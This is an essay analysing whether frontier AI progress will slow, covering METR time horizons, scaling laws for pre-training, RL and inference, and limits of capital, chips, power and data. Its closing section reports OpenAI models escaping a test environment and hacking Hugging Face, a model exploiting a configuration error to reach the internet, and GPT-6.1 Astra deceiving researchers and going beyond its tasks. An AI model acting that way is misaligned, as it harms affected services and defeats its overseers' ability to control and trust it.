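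Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's task suite is exhausted only at 50% success and still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He also notes that Mythos was close to trend on the ECI. He is right that a higher success threshold keeps the suite useful for longer, because it shortens the horizon to lengths where METR has more tasks. The 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% curve but sits much lower, so it shows less ability but no slowdown.

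Kinniment and colleagues extended the suite in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models do such work now, but measuring how fast they are improving will require repeating the tests.

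Another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which spending on an AI agent or a human researcher would buy the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is better value. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from the spring of 2026, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Those gains are small, but volunteers had already optimised the record heavily.

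### Shorter horizons inside the companies

The best evidence against taking these trends at face value comes from real work at OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with the length of task that AI completes in that work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

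He also gives a larger gap for the best model available on 1 September, whose ECI score implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which must therefore be about 12 and 9 minutes. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer because they compare the same models on both sides.

These measurements don't all define success the same way. METR gives an agent a self-contained task, and a program grades the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish real research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. If a researcher steps in, the task doesn't count as a success, even if the agent did most of it. Naam's Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and Google may define success differently from OpenAI.

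OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on his figure. The last two rows of the table come from drawing METR's logistic curve through the two rates above them, as if every task in one group took 2.8 hours and every task in the other took 5.7.

| OpenAI's agents, working alone | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
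| Implied horizon at 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, so his level for OpenAI looks about right. Part of the gap was to be expected, because METR's tasks differ from real ones. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents, few make the model economise on a scarce resource, and few punish a mistake. METR also reports that scores drop substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

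If AI time horizons were always 33 times shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, they would still double at the same rate. Progress on real work would trail by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. That delay would matter a great deal to anyone planning around a date, but it wouldn't make a plateau more likely.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress, would predict. The table partly supports this. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter in seven months. On METR's tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. OpenAI's agents may be getting much better at long tasks without becoming much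 more reliable on short ones.

The 80% figures are shaky, though, because they are extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours to much shorter ones. They are also sensitive to an objection that Naam lists among the replies to his essay, that some tasks are impossible. A real task can fail at any length, for example because the experiment was misconceived or the agent lacked access to something. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of OpenAI's tasks were like that. On the remaining tasks, the 80% horizon would have risen from about 17 minutes in March to 33 in October. That is still far below the six or seven hours that the ECI suggests for those models, but it is nearly a doubling in seven months, and most of the apparent slowdown would be gone. Counting the tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length would do more to settle the dispute than another extrapolation.

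Two other replies on Naam's list are weaker. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, but the tie between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 shows an error of around 50% for a single model, far less than a factor of 33. The other is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Its public models weren't far ahead in June, when Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best by less than one ECI point. Its unreleased models could be further ahead, and Naam complains, with some justification, that Anthropic publishes too little to tell.

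A single internal horizon also averages over very different jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to hand over only what agents do well.

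### The first year of a real plateau

The table compares the next year under two scenarios: METR's time horizon keeps growing, doubling every four months, or frontier AI stops improving tomorrow.

| Measure | After a year of growth | After a year of plateau | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record | Up about 14 points | Up a point or so, by luck | Developers may be holding back stronger models |
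| METR's 50% horizon | Up eightfold | Unchanged, give or take a factor of two | With too few long tasks, it looks flat in both cases |
| Benchmark with room left | Still climbing | Stuck well short of 100% | Faulty questions can stop scores early |
| Success on internal tasks | Up | Probably still up for a while | Staff learn to get more out of the same models |
| Expenditure horizon | Up | Possibly still up | Cheaper AI raises it without any new ability |

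The ECI would probably give the earliest public warning of a slowdown. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and its 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model runs from 166 to 176. If progress stopped that day with the best model on the trend line, new models that only matched its score would fall below the interval within about four months. The evidence for a slowdown would be stronger if several benchmarks stalled at middling scores at the same time, since saturation can't explain a score of 40%.

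Even a flat year wouldn't prove that a stall was lasting. On Epoch's current figures, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024. The frontier rose by only 0.3 points in those nearly twelve months, but it had risen by another 36 by June 2026.

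## Why do returns to computing power diminish?

Developers can use computing power to improve an AI model by training a larger model on more text (pre-training), giving it more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or letting the finished model think for longer before it answers. In all three cases, each equal addition of compute achieves less than the one before, and further gains of similar size have required multiplying the amount of compute.

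### The scaling law for pre-training

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

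- The 1.69 is the irreducible error. Even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will pick. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%, taking a geometric average.
- The second term is the error due to the model's limited size. It shrinks as the model gets more parameters.
- The third term is the error due to limited training. It shrinks as the model sees more text.

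The last two terms together are the reducible error. The models Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) used the same amount of training compute. The formula gives an error of 0.05 from size and 0.25 from data for Gopher, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Gopher was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

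Developers had built models like Gopher partly because of a 2020 scaling law. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend multiplying both by about three. By their formula, Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and data lowered the reducible error about as much as quadrupling Gopher's compute would have.

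### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens uses compute $C \approx 6ND$. For a fixed $C$, the loss is lowest when shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer reduces it. At that point the two reducible terms of the loss, one for size and one for data, are in a fixed ratio, so they shrink in proportion as the budget grows.

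Suppose a developer wants to divide both terms by $k$. The model must then grow by a factor of $k^{1/0.34}$ and the data by $k^{1/0.28}$. The compute grows by the product of the two:

$$k^{\,1/0.34 \,+\, 1/0.28} \approx k^{6.5}$$

The reducible error is therefore proportional to $C^{-0.154}$. Using ten times the compute reduces it to $10^{-0.154}$, or 70%, of its previous value, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The table starts from a reducible error of 0.24, close to Chinchilla's.

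| Compute | Reducible error | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.24 | 1.93 | |
| 10× | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 100× | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| 1,000× | 0.08 | 1.77 | 0.035 |
| 10,000× | 0.06 | 1.75 | 0.025 |

The exact exponents are in dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and challenged both the published fit and its confidence intervals. The formula's results also differ somewhat from those of the other two methods in the original paper. It gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, but the team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion.

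The 70% figure isn't very sensitive to the exact exponents. If both were 0.28, ten times the compute would leave 72% of the reducible error, and if both were 0.34, it would leave 68%. Even exponents of 0.5, which Hoffmann and colleagues mention as a theoretical value for simple networks, would leave 56%. Extrapolating beyond their experiments is a bigger worry, because their largest models had about 16 billion parameters and the team saw slight curvature in how the best achievable loss fell with compute.

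Under a power law like this, returns diminish but never reach zero. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible error. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the reducible error falls along a straight line, whereas a logistic curve would bend. If compute grows exponentially, the reducible error falls by the same percentage every year. Diminishing returns to compute are therefore compatible with steady progress over time, as long as someone pays for the growth in compute.

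### From prediction error to ability

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 8%, from 1.93 to 1.77, and the loss has a floor at 1.69. The resulting gain in ability could be trivial or huge, because most tokens in ordinary text are either easy or impossible to guess, and the errors that remain may include those that matter most, such as getting the next step of a proof wrong.

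In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims that people often confuse. One is that error falls as a power law of compute, which experiments can test. The other is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls. They argue that nobody can falsify the second claim, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. This weakens confident forecasts that useful new skills will follow from a smooth fall in error, or that they have run out because error is falling only slightly.

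Some estimates relate spending directly to a skill instead of to the loss. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, looked at how often AI-written programs pass their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. CSET projected a rate of about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. Each tenfold increase in the budget leaves 70% to 80% of the failures in place, much like the reducible error above.

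By the time CSET published these figures, record pass rates had already exceeded the trillion-dollar projection, because people had found better ways to use existing models. Even if the projection was right about compute, it was useless as a forecast of AI capabilities.

### Reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most detailed public case that reinforcement learning (RL) scales badly. His October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest against RL compute, and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord infers that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

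Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 supports this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

These figures are easier to compare as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. If $I$ is inference compute and $R$ is RL compute, a rough summary is

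$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\propto\; I^{0.6}\, R^{0.3}$$

where $p$ is the share of problems solved. Ten times the inference compute multiplies the odds by about four, and ten times the RL compute multiplies them by about two. The formula predicts 85% for the o3 chart, close to the 88% that OpenAI reported.

RL still gave good returns for little added compute, because developers started from almost none. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total compute used for training, assuming that RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute and pre-training stays the same size.

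| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Tenfold more RL multiplies the total bill by | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | Doubles them |
| 10% | 1.8 | Doubles them |
| 100% | 5.5 | Doubles them |
| 1,000% | 9.2 | Doubles them |

In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training (the third row of the table). Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from ten times more RL, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

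Ord also estimates how much more RL compute would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Estimates by Epoch AI and others suggest that about 1,000 times more inference compute has the same effect. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, it would need about a millionfold increase. Ord calculates that for a model like Grok 4, this would require a million times the training compute and five years of the world's electricity production.

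The millionfold figure is the product of several rough estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If RL were 60% as effective as inference per tenfold increase, instead of 50%, the figure would be 100,000, which is still far out of reach. The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion, because the RL curves come from one company and one mathematics contest. Ord's comparison between o3 and GPT-5 adds little, since he doesn't know how much RL compute GPT-5 used and infers it from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

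The more serious objection is that Ord's figures describe the RL methods of 2024 and 2025, and a company that finds better methods won't have to scale those a millionfold. Ord notes that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training does, because the model may work through a long solution and learn only whether the answer was right. That explains the poor returns, but it may also leave a lot of room for methods that let the model learn more from each attempt.

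After his essay appeared, Epoch's index kept rising at its earlier pace until at least June 2026. This counts against his most pessimistic conclusion, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. It doesn't refute his estimates of the returns to RL, because he had allowed for one more jump and models can also score higher by thinking for longer. Developers keep their training figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from RL, from inference or from better methods.

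### Inference compute

Ord attributes most of the improvement from the first reasoning models to longer thinking. RL made the model somewhat better at a fixed length of reasoning, but it helped more by making much longer reasoning useful, about 30 times longer in one example. He finds that 100 times more inference compute often raises a score from 20% to 80%, as it did for Anthropic's first reasoning model on AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Sometimes the gains are smaller, or the score levels off below 80% however long the model thinks.

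A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of users, but it pays for inference with every answer. In the Oxford preprint version of his essay, Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will require many times more reasoning tokens, which will make the models much more expensive to run.

Whether extra inference compute is worth the cost depends on the task. If an answer costs 10 cents, using 100 times more compute raises the cost to $10. Hardly anyone would pay that for help with an email, but it is cheap compared with a day of a skilled engineer's time. Another factor of 100 raises the cost to $1,000, and far fewer tasks are worth that much. So unless the cost of running the models falls fast enough to offset these increases, inference compute can keep raising the best performance on a few valuable problems after ordinary users have stopped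 seeing any difference.

### Hooker and the AI100 panel

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further than Ord, arguing in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. According to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), her main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard for open models. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not how well a model does on actual tasks.

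Her second argument is sound, for the reasons above. The comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to compute, which also depends on how much text the model was trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run, so a small model may still have taken a lot of compute to train.

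The models that did better in these comparisons were also newer. The comparisons therefore show that training methods and data have improved, but not that extra compute achieves nothing once a developer has those improvements. Testing that requires comparing small and large training runs that use the same methods. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with their 400 models and found that more compute kept lowering the loss.

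If Hooker is right about how fast the link between compute and performance is changing, laws that use training compute to identify capable models will keep missing some of them. Hooker examined such rules in an earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that the panel finds scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the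 panel expects further progress to depend on better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning.

Hooker was one of the twelve panel members, so the report isn't independent support for her view. It also doesn't forecast a plateau. Another main finding is that the past five years brought unprecedented progress, and that the next five should surprise people just as much if the pace continues. The panel expects developers to change how they make progress, but the pace could stay the same.

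### What has to continue

AI kept improving despite diminishing returns because developers multiplied their compute and new methods arrived before the old ones became too expensive. Both have to continue for AI to keep improving.

The first condition is demanding. The table uses the exponent of 0.154 and assumes that pre-training methods stay the same.

| Growth in training compute | Yearly fall in reducible error | Time to halve it |
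|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 19% | 3.3 years |
| Twofold a year | 10% | 6.5 years |
| 50% a year | 6% | 11 years |
| None | 0% | Never |

The OECD's figure for frontier models since 2010 is slightly higher than the one in the first row. A developer that adds the same number of chips every year soon falls behind this pace. In its second year its compute doubles and the error falls by 10%, but in its eleventh year its compute grows by only a tenth and the error falls by about 1.5%. The curve does not show whether there will be enough money, chips, power and data for anything like fourfold growth to continue.

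The same growth in compute improves models less through RL than through pre-training. Once RL accounts for most of the compute used in training, fourfold growth a year allows a tenfold increase about every 20 months. At that rate, Ord's millionfold increase in RL would take ten years, while the hundredfold increase in pre-training that he considers equivalent would take a little over three. RL in its present form can't repeat the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025, because those gains depended on how little compute it used at the start.

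New methods matter so much because they can start small, as RL did, so that their first tenfold increases in compute cost almost nothing. On Epoch's index, which is only a rough guide here, the record has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived as the best scores of models without reasoning training did. If RL and longer thinking stopped producing gains and nothing replaced them, but compute for pre-training kept growing as before, progress might slow to roughly the older rate. A plateau would also require compute to stop growing, or the remaining gains in prediction to stop producing measurable abilities.

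## Could money, chips, power or data run short?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth requires money, chips, electricity and text, and at least one of these will run short between 2027 and 2030, according to most published estimates. Forecasters usually expect compute to grow more slowly after that, which would slow progress at the frontier rather than cause a plateau.

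### Investment by the cloud companies

A few large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI chips. Their capital expenditure (capex) has grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of over $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised that to $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

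The nearest limit is their own cash. Amazon's free cash flow over the past twelve months fell to minus $42.4 billion, and Meta's third-quarter capex exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis. The companies are borrowing to cover the difference. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash coming in.

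Analysts expect the large cloud companies' capital spending to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Annual growth would drop from 87% in 2026 to about 9% in 2028. Such forecasts have recently been too low. Analysts' earlier projections for 2026 were below the $770 billion that Epoch's trend implied. However, Oracle expects its capital spending to fall in its 2029 fiscal year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend clearly more in 2027 and has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to the same report.

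AI developers can also borrow against revenue they don't have yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, for a programme the company announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion of this for Google-designed chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $30 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed part, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026, but the lenders, the guarantors and Anthropic are all betting on the same revenue growth, so these deals are weak evidence of how much anyone would lend after a bad year.

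### Threefold growth from $50 billion

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose this spending keeps tripling. From a base of $B$, it reaches a level $S$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/B)}{\ln 3}$$

years. The table compares it with Alphabet's current revenue and with US GDP. Alphabet took in $127.5 billion in the third quarter, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, or about $510 billion a year. Epoch equates roughly $1 trillion with 3% of US GDP, which puts GDP at about $33 trillion. Both stay fixed here for simplicity.

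| Year | OpenAI's compute spending | Share of Alphabet's revenue | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | 10% | 0.15% |
| 2027 | $150 billion | 29% | 0.5% |
| 2028 | $450 billion | 88% | 1.4% |
| 2029 | $1,350 billion | 265% | 4% |
| 2030 | $4,050 billion | 794% | 12% |

OpenAI's compute bill would pass 1% of US GDP in 2028 and exceed Alphabet's entire revenue in 2029. The initial $50 billion covers all of OpenAI's compute, including answering users, so spending on training alone starts lower. Counting only training would delay each date by only one year if training is a third of the bill, or by about two years if it is a tenth.

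Cheaper chips also help only a little. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so tripling compute each year still requires spending to grow 2.3-fold annually. At that rate, OpenAI's bill would pass $1 trillion in 2030 instead of 2029.

Developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while because they can take a larger share of it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Continuing to quadruple it every year would then require capital spending to more than double every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds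 up economic growth.

Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly when this happens. Even with flat capex, companies add new and better chips every year, and they can keep doing research with the compute they have.

### Chips and construction times

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch says these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

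Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers have trained for longer. Frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Beyond that length, a developer would be better off waiting for newer chips and methods before starting. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips at once.

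Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected in 2024 that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of $9 \times 10^{29}$ arithmetic operations, with a range from $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$. If the trend continued at fivefold growth a year, a developer would reach the low end of that range in late 2028 and the central estimate in early 2030.

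Longer waits for compute may slow growth before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates how long developers wait at different scales of investment.

| Investment in compute | Main thing to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About 6 months |
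| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip plant | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip plant | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors prefer to see what one generation earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times delay each round of investment. If Epoch's trend continued, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to about 2035.

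OpenAI's spending on compute has not slowed yet. Epoch started from growth of 2.2-fold a year, but the company's compute bill roughly tripled in 2026. Some builders also finish data centres much faster than the one to two years that Epoch considers typical. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. New chip plants are harder to speed up. In the tripling scenario, OpenAI's yearly bill passes $300 billion in 2028, so any new plant needed to supply the chips should already be under construction.

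AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage of it would delay finished AI chips even if the plants that make the processors had spare capacity. Epoch's lead-time table doesn't include memory, so it may understate the delay.

### Power

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 by the end of 2027, capacity would be growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach 30 gigawatts by the end of 2028. All the world's AI compute currently draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

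Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch assumes two to three years for those that serve AI, so a plant ordered now would open in late 2028 or 2029. Until then, developers mostly have to find sites that already have a large grid connection and the necessary permits. Anthropic partly avoids this constraint by using five sites from several builders, which together provide 1.4 gigawatts for computing equipment. More efficient chips also provide more computing power from the same electricity. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while its power capacity tripled.

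Microsoft had the money to spend the $50 billion it had forecast for the third quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers of data-centre capacity delivered late. The shortfall alone doesn't show whether power, chips or construction caused the delay.

### Text

Under the Chinchilla formula, training text should grow roughly with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer needs about 2.2 times as much text each year, and the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than that. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that models would use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032.

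*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training data will run short sooner for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Such models may do best with 240 training tokens per active parameter instead of the usual 20. The post considers a training budget of $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations plausible for 2026. By the rule $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is operations, $N$ is active parameters and $D$ is training tokens, that budget would call for 400 trillion tokens at 240 per parameter, but only about 115 trillion at 20. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, and much of that is junk.

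Developers can train on the same text up to about five times without losing much of the benefit. Five passes through Common Crawl would provide 1,200 trillion tokens, three times what the post's 2026 model needs. Data needs grow with the square root of compute, so this would support a model trained with nine times as much compute, or about 16 months of growth at fivefold a year. Other sources could extend the supply further. Epoch estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and thinks images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training.

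The date of a data shortage matters less now that developers use reinforcement learning, which trains models on problems with checkable answers. Developers can keep making more of these problems, so the amount of text on the web can't be used to predict when the supply will run out. Many of the problems come as environments, such as a simulated office or a software project with tests, in which the model acts and receives a score. Good environments are still hard to build for work that a program can't grade. Synthetic data, which is training text written by models, has a similar weakness, because without a way to check it, the next model learns the mistakes too.

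### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how METR's time horizon would respond. They start from two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the compute used for experiments. $A$ measures how much better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute. Experiments improve the algorithms, although new ideas may become harder to find as $A$ rises. If training and experimental compute grow at the same steady rate $g$, the growth rate of the time horizon settles at

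$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

To test whether $\gamma$ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They call the evidence limited. If returns do fall at larger scales, the delays would be longer than in their main forecast.

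That forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The dates already look too late, because the model assumes that time horizons double every seven months, and they have grown faster than that since 2024. If they doubled every four months from the 16 hours that Claude Mythos reached, they would pass a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027. The faster growth also casts doubt on the model itself, because Epoch finds no matching acceleration in training compute. New methods may have raised the growth rate without faster growth in compute, and they could do so again.

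If compute stopped growing entirely, which Whitfill and colleagues don't forecast, their equations imply that the direct contribution of growing training runs would end at once. With the value of $\lambda/\beta$ they cite for OpenAI, about 0.95, this would cut the time horizon's growth rate roughly in half. Experiments on the existing chips would keep improving the algorithms, but by a smaller percentage each year. The time horizon would keep rising with no ceiling, but ever more slowly, until the slowdown became hard to tell from a plateau.

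All of this assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. When the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth still reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. The model explicitly excludes AI systems that speed up research enough to overcome a compute shortage.

### Stopping by choice

A developer can also stop training even when it has all the inputs it needs. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes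 on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a company statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, its second such pause, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after cutting off internet access and fixing flaws that its own agents had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

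OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), and training is running again.

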